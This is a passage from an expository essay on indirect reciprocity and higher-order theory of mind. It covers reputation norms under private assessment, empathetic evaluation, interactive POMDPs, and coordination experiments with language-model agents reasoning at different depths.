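Researchers could look for nested beliefs in networks like those of Weis and colleagues by adding partners whose beliefs they know exactly. A Bayesian Reciprocator would work because its belief about the network is a number that researchers can calculate after every move. They could then check whether a probe can read this number from the network's memory.

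A successful probe might still detect only the network's record of its own moves, since the reciprocator bases its belief on those moves. To rule this out, the researchers could sometimes show the reciprocator a move the network didn't make, and let the network see the deception. The probe's output should then match what the reciprocator believes rather than what the network did. If the network uses its representation of that belief, altering the representation should change how the network responds to the reciprocator's next refusal.

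A test for excused refusals needs more players. Bob either gives to someone else or keeps, and Alice then refuses Bob. Carol, a trained network, sees both acts and also what Alice was shown of Bob's. She then decides whether to give to Alice, who may be able to help her later. Simple standing and a model of Alice's beliefs predict different choices when Alice is uninformed or misinformed:

| What Bob did | What Alice saw | Carol's choice under simple standing | Carol's choice if she models Alice's beliefs |
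|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Bob keeping | Give | Give |
| Kept | Nothing | Give | Keep |
| Gave | Bob giving | Keep | Keep |
| Gave | Bob keeping | Keep | Give |

Carol's training would have to include players who see different things, or she would have no reason to learn that this difference matters. The test should use payoffs that are new to her, so she can't succeed by remembering how similar histories turned out.

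## What happens when observers disagree

A label can replace a belief only if everyone uses the same label. Under private assessment, each observer keeps her own list of who is good and who is bad. These lists can differ because observers see different acts or misread the same one.

### How one misreading spreads

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol think well of one another and all follow stern judging. Bob gives to Carol, but Alice mistakes the gift for a refusal and labels Bob bad. When Alice next has a chance to give to Bob, she refuses and still considers herself good. Bob and Carol see her refuse a good person, so they label her bad. Bob then refuses to give to Alice. Carol approves, but Alice counts this as his second offence. Nobody has been selfish, and all three have applied the same rule correctly to what they saw. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) use a similar three-person example in *Evolutionary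 stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* to show how a single error grows.

Whether the disagreement spreads further depends on the rule. Suppose Carol thinks Bob is good, Dan thinks he is bad, and both watch Alice interact with him.

| Alice's act | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives to Bob | Both call her good | Both call her good | Only Carol calls her good | Only Carol calls her good |
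| Refuses Bob | Both call her bad | Only Dan calls her good | Only Dan calls her good | Both call her bad |

Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about the recipient will disagree about the donor too, whatever she does. Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about a given person, and let e be the chance that an observer records the wrong label by mistake. Exactly one of the two makes a mistake with probability s = 2e(1 − e), and this turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse. After everyone has acted once as donor, the chance of disagreement is

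d′ = d(1 − s) + (1 − d)s

For any error rate e above zero, two observers eventually disagree half the time, as often as they would by chance. If e is 0.02 and everyone agrees at the start, disagreement reaches 28% after ten rounds and 40% after twenty. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki reach the same result with a different method. Half the population thinks well of any given player, whether that player follows stern judging or defects, so defectors can always invade.

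Under simple standing, a gift ends the disagreement because both observers approve of it. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find that this rule can be stable under private assessment, and that people then cooperate at a rate of about 1 − 2e when errors are rare.

### The leading eight without shared labels

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all the leading eight rules. They let each rule compete with unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors in a population of 50, where helping cost the helper 1 and gave the recipient 5. Each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing an act, and anyone who saw it had a 5% chance of misreading it. On average, about 45 bystanders saw each act and about two of them misread it.

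The eight rules, numbered L1 to L8, differ only in three assessments of how people treat a bad recipient. The last two columns show the share of time players used each rule and the share they used the strategy of always defecting.

| Rule | Good donor gives to bad | Bad donor gives to bad | Bad donor refuses bad | Rule in use | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30% | 66% |
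| L2 (consistent standing) | Bad | Good | Bad | 89% | 11% |
| L3 (simple standing) | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% | 99% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L6 (stern judging) | Bad | Bad | Good | 0% | 100% |
| L7 (staying) | Good | Bad | Bad | 24% | 70% |
| L8 (judging) | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50% | 50% |

Under L3 to L6, as under simple standing, defectors can earn good labels by refusing to help each other. In a population with equal numbers of defectors, unconditional helpers and followers of the rule, the followers thought well of 31% of defectors under L3 and L4, 42% under L5 and 50% under L6. Followers of L8, by contrast, end up thinking badly of everyone and never cooperate, so L8 ties with defection.

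Only consistent standing does well against both rivals, and even then average cooperation rarely exceeds 65%. Hilbe and colleagues attribute this to slow recovery from disagreements. They calculated how a population recovers from a single disagreement if everyone sees every act and nobody makes another mistake. Populations that follow L1 or simple standing always recover, in roughly as many acts as there are people, and those that follow consistent standing always recover too, but more slowly. A population of 50 that follows stern judging or L8 needs about 175 acts to recover, and one time in fifty it never does, because one person and all the others end up permanently labelling each other bad. With two new misreadings at every act, a population has no error-free period in which to recover.

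Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) reports better results for some of these rules, but it tests only whether a rule that everyone already follows can resist a few unconditional helpers or defectors. The level of cooperation depends largely on how a rule judges a good donor who gives to a bad recipient. The four rules that approve of such a gift (L1, L3, L4 and L7) keep cooperation close to its maximum when errors are rare. The other four disapprove, and cooperation is about 80% under L2 and L5 and at most 50% under L6 and L8.

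Approving of these gifts has a price. Let b be the benefit of a gift, c its cost and e the small chance of a labelling error, with no action errors. Followers of the four approving rules give and receive help with probability 1 − 2e, so they earn (1 − 2e)(b − c). An unconditional helper always pays c, but she keeps a good label slightly more often and earns (1 − e)b − c. Her advantage is

e(b − 2c)

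An unconditional helper can therefore invade whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost, and defectors can then exploit her. In the example of Alice and Bob, the benefit is three times the cost, so none of the four rules would be stable. L2 and L5 are stable over a wider range because their followers sometimes mark unconditional helpers down.

In the earlier of the two papers, the stable range for simple standing widens as errors become rarer. The invading helper in that paper means to label everyone good but makes labelling errors like anyone else, so she sometimes refuses to help people and loses her advantage. Results in this field often depend on such details. Perret, Krellner and Han (2021) compared 258 strategies under private assessment in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* and found that, once errors occur, only unconditional defection resists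 all the others. They allowed many more kinds of invader than Fujimoto and Ohtsuki did. Hilbe and colleagues also let a population fall into defection by chance, and a rule that resists invaders may still be unable to restore cooperation.

### Judging a donor by the donor's own opinion

Suppose Carol thinks Bob is good and sees Alice refuse to help him. The refusal is unjustified given Carol's opinion of Bob, but it may be what the rule requires given Alice's. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) studies what happens when observers can judge a donor, such as Alice, by the donor's opinion of the recipient. The parameter E, for empathy, is the probability that an observer does this instead of using her own opinion.

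Each player follows one of three strategies: always give, always keep, or discriminate by giving only to players they consider good. A gift lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. An intended gift fails with probability 0.02, and an observer records the wrong label with probability 0.02. Each observer judges a donor on a different act, so opinions can differ even when every observer records the right label.

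The figures below, calculated from these error rates and the published equations, show how many observers think well of a typical player and of a lone defector in a population of discriminators.

| Rule | Discriminator, E = 0 | Defector, E = 0 | Discriminator, E = 1 | Defector, E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 50% | 50% | 96% | 6% |
| Simple standing | 83% | 18% | 96% | 6% |
| Image scoring | 34% | 2% | 34% | 2% |
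| Shunning | 2% | 2% | 34% | 2% |

Under stern judging with no empathy (E = 0), a defector receives as much help as anyone else and gives none. Even partial empathy makes a large difference. At E = 0.5, 83% of observers think well of a discriminator.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues first let the three strategies evolve in an infinite population. Depending on the initial mix of strategies, the population ends up either with only defectors or in a stable cooperative state. As E rises, more initial mixes lead to cooperation under stern judging, simple standing and shunning. Under stern judging and shunning, people in the cooperative state also cooperate more often. E has no effect under image scoring, because followers of that norm ignore the recipient's label.

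In simulated populations of 100, where chance and random experimentation keep the mix of strategies changing, stern judging produces the most cooperation when E is high, followed by simple standing and then image scoring. When E is near 0, image scoring comes first and stern judging does poorly. Shunning always comes last. Image scoring can rank first despite its low figure in the table. Discriminators lose their good labels under image scoring because it doesn't excuse justified refusals to help bad people, but its followers can always tell a habitual helper from a defector. An unconditional helper is seen as good by 96% of observers, and the simulated populations can include many such helpers.

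### When empathy can evolve

Radzvilavicius and colleagues also let E itself change, with individuals copying the level of empathy of more successful players. They began with a population of discriminators. With the payoffs and error rates above, their formulas give these results:

| Rule | If E starts low | If E starts higher |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Below 0.27, it falls to 0 | Above 0.27, it moves to 0.73 |
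| Shunning | Below 0.19, it falls to 0 | Above 0.19, it rises to 1 |

Once E reaches 0 under either rule, defectors take over. A larger benefit lowers both thresholds, so empathy can evolve from more starting points.

Under simple standing, empathy (E) moves to the same intermediate value wherever it starts, but discriminators are no longer stable there. Unconditional helpers spread among them, which makes empathy less useful, so E falls and unconditional helpers spread further. In the long run, E reaches 0 and defectors can invade the population.

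The equations also show why empathy can be an advantage. An empathetic observer finds more refusals justified, so she thinks well of more people and gives more often. The extra gifts use up some of her resources but improve her reputation, which can bring her more help. Empathy spreads only if that help is worth more than the gifts, which depends on how other people judge her.

### A small belief about a belief

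An observer who uses E has the simplest kind of second-order belief. Carol represents what Alice thinks of Bob and keeps it separate from her own opinion of him. Masuda and Santos (2019), in *A mathematical look at empathy*, describe such an observer as having some theory of mind. The belief contains one bit, good or bad, and Carol uses it only to judge one act. On the count of perspectives used earlier, she needs order 1 if "bad" merely summarises Bob's conduct, and order 2 if it means that Bob is selfish.

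This small addition recovers much of what is lost when assessment is private. Radzvilavicius and colleagues show that the equations for E = 1 are the same as those for public assessment. Observers who share no record can therefore do as well as those who do, provided they know what each donor thought, which supports the case for nested beliefs.

The model assumes observers know what someone else thinks of a third person. Masuda and Santos ask how an observer would find this out. Bayesian agents have to infer it and can get it wrong.

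### The misread gift

Alice and Bob have the same starting beliefs as before, with one slip in ten acts and a threshold of 1/3 for giving. This time Bob gives, but Alice sees a refusal. Her belief in him falls to 0.17, as it did when he refused, so she keeps.

Bob knows that he gave. If he assumes that Alice saw the gift, he expects a reciprocator in her place to trust him and to keep only by accident. If he allows a 10% chance that she misread him, the probability that a reciprocator would keep is

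0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The first product covers a reciprocator who misread the gift and meant to refuse, and the second covers one who saw it and slipped.

| What Bob assumes | Chance that a reciprocator keeps | Bob's belief that Alice is a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|
| She saw the gift | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| She misread it with probability 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| She certainly misread it | 0.90 | 0.64 |

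The figure of 0.26 is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.225 + 0.025). Nested beliefs have brought Bob's estimate closer to the truth than 0.17, but it is still below 1/3, so he keeps. He would give only if he put the chance of a misreading above the 19% threshold found earlier. Alice thinks he has now refused her twice for no good reason, so she lowers her belief in him to 0.02.

Alice can make the same allowance for misreading Bob. If she puts the probability of that at 0.1, her belief in him after the apparent refusal is also 0.26, and she still keeps. If the two already trusted each other, Alice would forgive a single apparent refusal and they would avoid the feud.

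Misreadings do similar damage in the simulations of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, where selfish players prevail once observers get 7.5% of acts wrong.

Bob could ask Alice what she saw. If he believed her, his belief would be 0.64 and cooperation could resume. But a selfish Alice would have reason to tell the same story. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, point out that empathy invites this kind of deception, because a donor can excuse her refusal to help by pretending to think badly of everyone she meets. Under stern judging with E = 1 and the error rates above, 98% of observers would think well of a defector who kept up this pretence, compared with 6% if they knew her real opinions.

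### Making opinions agree

The alternative is to remove the disagreement, so that nobody has to guess what others think. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin model a public institution as a panel of observers that announces one label for each person. A tolerant panel calls someone good if at least one member does, while a strict panel does so only if all members agree. The familiar model of public assessment is the special case in which the panel has one member.

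With a suitable panel, all four of the rules compared above can support high levels of cooperation, and two members are usually enough. Strict panels work best with stern judging and simple standing, and tolerant ones with image scoring and shunning. Suppose that, under image scoring, everyone uses the panel's labels to decide whom to help, and each member judges a donor on a different act. With one member, 34% of people have good labels, as before. With two members and a tolerant panel, a person loses her good label only if both members judge her bad, and the share rises above 99%.

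People must also be willing to follow the panel instead of their own judgement. In simulated populations of 50 discriminators under stern judging, following a strict panel often spreads from a single follower to the whole population. Private opinions are so random at first that a strict panel calls most people bad. The follower therefore gives very little, while about half of the others still think well of her. Cooperation comes later, as more people use the same labels. Once everyone follows the panel, a person who returns to private judgement does worse, because she sometimes refuses to give to people whom everyone else considers good.

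Empathetic populations often have less to gain from a panel because they already cooperate. The study assumes that a panel already exists and does not address how a population would set one up.

Gossip may align opinions without a formal institution. Hilbe and colleagues cite experimental evidence that gossip can change people's beliefs and align their later behaviour, even when they all saw the same act. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018) reports that the team also had early numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation.

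Another option is to replace the two labels with numerical scores, as Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) do in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. A single misreading then need not change someone's reputation from good to bad, much as Alice's graded belief let her overlook an apparent refusal by a trusted partner.

None of these remedies requires anyone to form beliefs about beliefs, but a panel or a gossip network needs witnesses. If Alice and Bob were alone when she misread his gift, nobody else can correct her.

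## How many levels of nesting help

When Bob kept by accident and Alice refused him in turn, he had to work out that she had lost faith in him, which takes order-2 theory of mind. To interpret his next gift correctly, she had to work out that he had understood her refusal, which takes order 3. He might need order 4 to interpret her reply, and the formulas of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues have no maximum order. Agents with finite time have to stop at some order, and how much they lose by stopping depends on the game and on how deeply their partners reason.

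### Starting from a player who models nobody

One way to keep the chain of beliefs about beliefs finite is to start with a player who ignores what others might do. In the level-k models of behavioural economics, this is the level-0 player. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and does the same, and so on.

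Suppose many people each choose a number from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to half the average wins. Level-0 players choose at random, so their average is about 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is level-0 and chooses 25, and a level-2 player assumes everyone else is level-1 and chooses 13. If it were common knowledge that everyone was rational, players would keep halving until they reached 1. In experiments, most people choose numbers near 25 or 13.

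In cognitive hierarchy models, a player can expect the other players to be a mixture of all the levels below her own. If a level-2 player thinks that half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1, she expects an average of 37.5 and chooses 19. Devaine and colleagues cite estimates by Camerer and co-authors that about 20% of people play at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2, with fewer at each level above that.

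These models mostly describe single decisions. A reciprocator also has to keep track of beliefs that change with every move.

### Planning over another agent's beliefs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends a standard planning method, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), to agents that model each other's beliefs. A POMDP describes an agent that has to act without being sure what state the world is in. The agent assigns each state a probability, revises the probabilities after every observation and chooses actions for their expected long-run reward. In a standard POMDP, other agents appear only as noise in the environment.

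In an interactive POMDP, the states cover the other agent as well as the world. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives a compact definition for an agent i that faces one other agent j:

IS_i,0 = S

IS_i,l = S × M_j,l−1 for l ≥ 1

S is the set of states of the physical world, and l is the depth of nesting. M_j,l−1 is the set of possible models of j at the level below, which can include j's beliefs, abilities and preferences. At level 0, i has beliefs only about the world. The full definition adds both agents' actions, the observations i can make, and functions for how actions change the world, the probability of each observation and i's reward. Neither agent can observe or directly alter the other's beliefs.

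If i is uncertain only about the world and j's belief, it revises its own belief b_i after an observation o_i as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

b_i′(s′, b_j′) ∝ Σ b_i(s, b_j) × P(a_j | b_j) × T(s′ | s, a) × O_i(o_i | s′, a) × O_j(o_j | s′, a)

Primes mark new values, and a stands for both agents' actions. The sum runs over every combination of earlier state s, earlier belief b_j, action a_j and observation o_j that would leave j with the belief b_j′. Agent i works out what j would do under each belief j might hold, how the world would change, and what j would then see and come to believe. It weights each possibility by how well it fits what i has just observed.

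Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. A player gains 10 points for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door and loses 1 for listening. A listener hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Once either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and earlier growls no longer help locate it, so Alice wants to know whether Bob is about to open one.

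Neither Alice nor Bob knows where the tiger is, and Alice knows that Bob doesn't know. She therefore predicts that he will listen, as she does. The third column shows her probabilities before she takes account of what she hears. She then hears a growl on the left, multiplies the first two rows by 0.85 and the last two by 0.15, and rescales them so that they sum to 1.

| Tiger | Bob's belief that it is on the left | Alice's prediction | After she hears a growl on the left |
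|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 85% | 0.425 | 0.72 |
| Left | 15% | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Right | 85% | 0.075 | 0.02 |
| Right | 15% | 0.425 | 0.13 |

Alice is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, but only about 75% sure that Bob thinks so too.

This helps her plan. In a three-round version, she begins with no information about Bob's belief. After one round, she can put the probability that he will listen again at 0.97, while a planner that treats him as noise would still put it at 0.8.

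All this needs only level 1, because Bob's belief is about the tiger. At level 2, Alice's states would also include Bob's beliefs about what she believes.

### How quickly the models multiply

Suppose each player considers three types for every other player, as in the examples of Alice and Bob. Alice then needs three models of Bob. Each contains three models of Alice, which makes nine at the second level and 27 at the third. If Carol joins them, Alice needs six models, and each of those contains six more.

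| Players | Models at level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| 10 | 27 | 729 | 19,683 |

These figures are upper limits because a program can reuse a model that turns up more than once. According to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, planning at depth l with two agents and up to M models at each level requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, and even one can be very hard to solve.

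*Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez et al., 2026) measured how belief records and processing time grew with nesting depth in a simulated mobile-phone network run by five language-model agents. Each agent's belief record grew from size 1 at depth 0 to 5, 21 and 85 at depths 1, 2 and 3, as expected if every model contained models of four others. Processing time grew more slowly, from 0.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per message.

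### Partners who reason equally deeply

Besides the computation it takes, finite nesting has a built-in error. A level-2 agent models partners only at levels 0 and 1, so it is wrong about any partner as sophisticated as itself. Adding a level doesn't fix this if the partner adds one too.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that their agents may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. A fully optimal agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself. They consider full optimality impossible for this reason, and compare this limit to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

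The error is a problem for reciprocators because they most need to recognise agents like themselves. Suppose Alice and Bob both reason at order 2 and each assumes the other reasons at order 1. After his slip and her refusal, Bob understands why she refused, and he gives. But Alice assumes he can't have considered her loss of faith in him, so she mistakes him for an altruist, as in the earlier example, and keeps refusing him. At order 3 she would have understood the gift and reciprocated.

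If Alice and Bob both reason at order 3, the error comes one move later and does less harm. Alice returns the gift. Bob assumes she reasons at order 2 and expects that a reciprocator would keep refusing, so he suspects that she is an altruist. His belief that she is a reciprocator drops from 0.64 to 0.5, whereas a correct model would have raised it to 0.9. But 0.5 is still above the threshold of 1/3, so he gives anyway. A fourth order would improve his estimate here without changing what he does.

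### Depth in competition, coordination and trade

Devaine and colleagues simulated agents of orders 0 to 4. An order-0 agent learns how often its partner makes each choice. Higher-order agents try to infer how the partner learns, and from order 2 upwards they also estimate the partner's order, which they assume is lower than their own. Each pair played 512 rounds of two games. In hide-and-seek, one player wins if the two players' choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The second game resembles Rabin's opera and boxing match, in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one.

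In hide-and-seek, the agent with the higher order of theory of mind won, but its margin was smaller when the gap between the two agents' orders was wider. Only order-4 agents remained after simulated evolution. In the coordination game, agents gained nothing by going beyond order 2, and the population settled at about one-third order-1 and two-thirds order-2 agents.

Two agents of order 0, or two of order 1, coordinated badly. Two of order 2 did well because one mistook its partner for order 0 and the other mistook its partner for order 1, so they behaved like a pair one order apart.

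Cooperation in this study means settling on the same choice. Devaine and colleagues report that their agents defect in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever their order. These agents seek only their own payoffs, and deeper reasoning doesn't change that.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, found that in competitive games, orders 1 and 2 of theory of mind gave a clear advantage, order 3 a small one and order 4 almost none. Their agents played rock-paper-scissors, two variants with five options, and a bidding game, each time against an opponent one order lower. In the bidding game, where scores ran from −1 to 1, an order-3 agent averaged more than 0.1 only against order-2 opponents that never learned.

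De Weerd and colleagues attribute this to how an order-2 opponent reacts to being outwitted. Each agent relies on whichever order of reasoning has recently predicted well. Once the order-3 agent gets ahead, none of the opponent's predictions come true, so the opponent loses confidence in them and gradually returns to playing like an order-0 agent. When the order-3 agent adapts, the opponent recognises the new pattern and changes again, so the order-3 agent never faces a stable strategy. The researchers also report that in rock-paper-scissors, remembering more of the opponent's past moves seemed to help more than modelling its mind. In the bidding game, theory of mind had benefits that memory did not provide.

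Trade is closer to the donation game because the parties' interests partly conflict and partly agree. The same three researchers studied it in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014). Order 1 helped agents make better offers, and order 2 helped further because agents could consider the competing offers others might make. Returns diminished above order 2. In their *Negotiating with other minds* (2017), order 1 was of limited use, while order 2 helped greatly by letting agents reason about how to communicate their interests. Another negotiation study by de Weerd found that theory of mind brought higher scores when more features of the environment changed over time, which fits Qi and Vul's results for games with varying payoffs.

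Deeper nesting can also make cooperation worse. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated a game in which only one player knows where both players' tokens should end up, and can tell the other only by moving a token around a small grid. First- and second-order theory of mind could help a pair establish a code faster, but in some cases agents cooperated better when they reasoned at lower orders.

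### How deeply people reason

In games played once, most people seem to use order 0 or 1. People can use higher orders in repeated games, though they often need many rounds. The participants in *Negotiating with other minds* used order 2 without prompting when their software trading partner was capable of it.

People can reason beyond order 2. *Socially smart software agents entice people to use higher-order theory of mind* reports an experiment with the Mod game, a much larger variant of rock-paper-scissors. Participants adapted to the order of their software opponent. When they knew their opponent was of order 2 or 3, they used up to order 4 and got better results. In many experiments, people may therefore reason at low orders because their opponents give them no reason to go further.

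### Language models that anticipate each other

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether two partners' orders of theory of mind need to fit together. They built agents of orders 0, 1 and 2 from the language model LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct. An agent of order 1 or 2 first predicts what a partner one order below it would do, then chooses the best response.

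In the simplest task, two agents choose A or B at the same time without communicating. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. A game lasts 15 rounds, so each agent can score at most 75 points. Mu and colleagues started every game from a round in which both agents had made the same choice, and ran each pairing 30 times. The agents remembered either the partner's last choice or how often the partner had made each choice so far.

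| Orders of the two agents | Average score with one-step memory | Average score with longer memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16 or 22, depending on which was player 1 |

The scores with one-step memory follow from what each agent does after both have chosen A:

| Order | What it expects of its partner | What it chooses |
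|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no separate prediction and responds to the last A | B |
| 1 | An order-0 partner will switch to B | A |
| 2 | An order-1 partner will stay with A | B |

Two order-1 agents each wait for the other to switch, so both stay with A indefinitely. If both agents switch, they move to B together and then back to A. If one switches and the other stays, they differ immediately and have no reason to change again. With longer memory, agents that keep switching eventually have a history of choosing A and B about equally often. The language model then has no clear basis for choosing, and occasional random variation in its choices can let the pair coordinate.

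Coordination in this game depends on one agent staying and the other switching. By the same reasoning, an order-3 agent would stay, so it should coordinate perfectly with order 0 despite being three orders away. A rule with no theory of mind also does well. An agent that tosses a coin until the choices differ and then repeats its choice fails in one round on average and scores about 70 with any of these partners, including a copy of itself.

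Pairs one order apart did best in more complicated tasks too. In two grid mazes with a limit of 30 steps, they finished in 6 to 8 steps on average, while most other pairs averaged close to 30. In a cooking game with a limit of 100 steps, they took 44 to 51 steps, while the other pairs took 84 to 100.

### Estimating a partner's order

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that adapts to its partner. It runs three simulated partners, one for each order, and compares their predictions with the real partner's moves. One version, Follow-the-Leader, relies on the simulated partner that has made the fewest wrong predictions. The other, Hedge, picks one at random, favouring those with fewer mistakes. Each mistake cuts a simulated partner's weight in the draw to about 37% of its previous value.

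Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with partners of order 0 or 2 and 70 with partners of order 1, so it lost at most one round. Two copies of it scored 0 because both make the same guess about each other, find it wrong in the same round and revise it in the same way. An agent that estimates its partner's order still treats that order as fixed, so the problem of equal depth returns when the partner is estimating too. Two Hedge agents escape this problem because their random selections eventually differ, and they averaged 68 with one-step memory and 64 with the longer memory.

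The adaptive agents also played the cooking game with a partner trained by reinforcement learning. They mostly classified it as order 0, giving that order an average weight of 0.80 under Follow-the-Leader and 0.55 under Hedge. Mu and colleagues conclude that the partner shows no genuine theory of mind from the adaptive agent's perspective. But the test compares only three patterns of behaviour, so it could miss a trained agent that models its partner in some other way.

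How well the two agents' orders fit together mattered less in a version with three options, where any move by the partner leaves two choices that succeed. Two order-1 agents with one-step memory averaged 54, while pairs of an order-1 and an order-2 agent averaged 47 or 61. Mu and colleagues also made the language model's answers more random in this version, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

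In all these tasks, both agents want the same outcome, so neither can be selfish and there are no refusals to excuse. The experiments are therefore evidence about how deep nesting should go, but not about whether nesting helps agents recognise when withholding is justified.

### Shallow nesting in working systems

Chergui and colleagues argue that agents should stop at exactly two levels of nesting. In their test, the network suffers an overload that four of the five agents never saw in training and mistake for a quiet period. One of those four has to decide whose report to trust. It acted correctly in 0% of trials at depth 0, 5% at depth 1, 100% at depth 2 and 8% at depth 3.

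The proposed explanation is that an agent needs the second level to compare a report with what the sender should have concluded from its data, while a third level concerns beliefs that no measurement of the network can check. This argument is based on one narrow scenario, and it is weaker for reciprocators because Alice can test her third-order belief about Bob by seeing whether he gives.

Order 1 is enough for some tasks. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) built a planner on the theory that agents act to bring about the observations they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. The planner stores its partner's beliefs separately from its own. At each of up to three steps ahead, it predicts what the partner would do, considers its own possible responses, and predicts what each of them would then see and believe.

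In one task, two agents have to swap corners on a 3 × 3 grid. Without theory of mind, both head for the centre, collide and stay stuck. When one of them uses the new planner, it expects its partner to cross the centre and goes around. In another task, both agents know where one apple is. The agent using the planner leaves that apple to its partner and finds another.

Pitliya and colleagues gave the planner its partner's goals in advance and left statistical tests over many runs to future work. The partner models nobody, so order 1 is the right depth for the planner. The researchers have not yet tried two such planners together. On the swapping task, each would expect the other to cross the centre, so both would go around it.

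## How the regress can be brought to an end

An agent that cuts the nesting off after a few levels is wrong about any partner who reasons as deeply as it does. To cover every level at once, an agent can assume that all the levels contain the same belief because everyone has seen the same things, or it can use a prediction method that still works when its partners use it too.

### One belief state for what both players have seen

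The Bayesian Reciprocator's update rule contains B_ji, the belief that player j holds about player i. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues replace it with a belief state that depends only on what both players have observed:

P(a_j | U, G, B_ji) = P(a_j | U, G, B_j∩i)

B_j∩i contains the beliefs an outsider would form after seeing exactly what i and j have both seen. The observations Alice shares with Bob are the same ones he shares with her, so B_j∩i and B_i∩j are identical. Bob's estimate of Alice's belief about him, her estimate of that estimate, and all higher-level estimates come from these shared observations.

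For Alice and Bob, the record needs one set of probabilities about each of them. The table shows how the record changes in the earlier example, where Bob keeps by accident, one act in ten is a slip, and a reciprocator gives if her belief is above 1/3. The last two columns show the probability of being a reciprocator.

| Act | Entry that predicts the act | What a reciprocator would intend | Entry for Bob | Entry for Alice |
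|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bob keeps | Alice's, 0.50 | Give | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Alice keeps | Bob's, 0.17 | Keep | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Bob gives | Alice's, 0.64 | Give | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Alice gives | Bob's, 0.50 | Give | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Reaching these figures previously took several levels of nesting, but the calculation now goes back through time instead of down through levels. Each row depends only on the row above it, and the top row contains the starting beliefs. The record does not include private facts, such as Bob's knowledge that his first refusal was an accident.

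In a larger population, an agent keeps a separate record for each group of players who have witnessed something together. If all meetings are private, it needs one record per partner, or nine in a population of ten. If everyone sees everything, it needs only one record, with an entry for each player. In both cases, the amount it must store grows in proportion to the number of players, N. Between these extremes, when different acts have different witnesses, there can be up to 2^N groups, which is 1,024 for ten players and more than a million for twenty.

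The simulations of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues stay well below that limit. Either the whole population sees an act or only the two or three players involved do, so ten players can form at most 166 groups of witnesses (45 pairs, 120 trios and the full population). The program also creates a record only when a new group arises. Where it can, it copies the record of the next larger group that contains the new one, because the new group saw the same events.

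The method assumes that when two players see an act, it becomes common knowledge between them. Observation errors break this assumption, but the method can go wrong even without them. Suppose Bob refuses Alice in private, and Alice then refuses Bob in front of Carol. Bob judges Alice by the record he shares with her, and his belief in her comes to 0.64. Carol has to use the record she shares with Alice, which doesn't include Bob's refusal. Bob's entry in that record is still 0.50, so Alice's refusal looks unprovoked and Carol's belief in her falls to 0.17.

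Carol could do better by allowing for events she hasn't seen, which the published formula doesn't do. If she thought there was an even chance that Bob had already wronged Alice, the refusal would leave her belief in Alice at 0.50.

### Why many levels can differ from all levels

Players who have several levels of shared knowledge may still behave very differently from players who have common knowledge. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with the electronic mail game. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) retells the game as a story about two hikers.

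Agnes and Bertram are climbing a mountain by different routes. They want to camp at the top, but if a storm is coming they would rather meet in a hut at the base. Each carries part of the camping gear, so the worst outcome is to end up in different places. Bertram sees a storm approaching and texts Agnes to meet at the base. The signal is unreliable, so he asks her to confirm. She does, and asks him to confirm that he got her reply. Each message that arrives adds a level to what they know about each other's knowledge.

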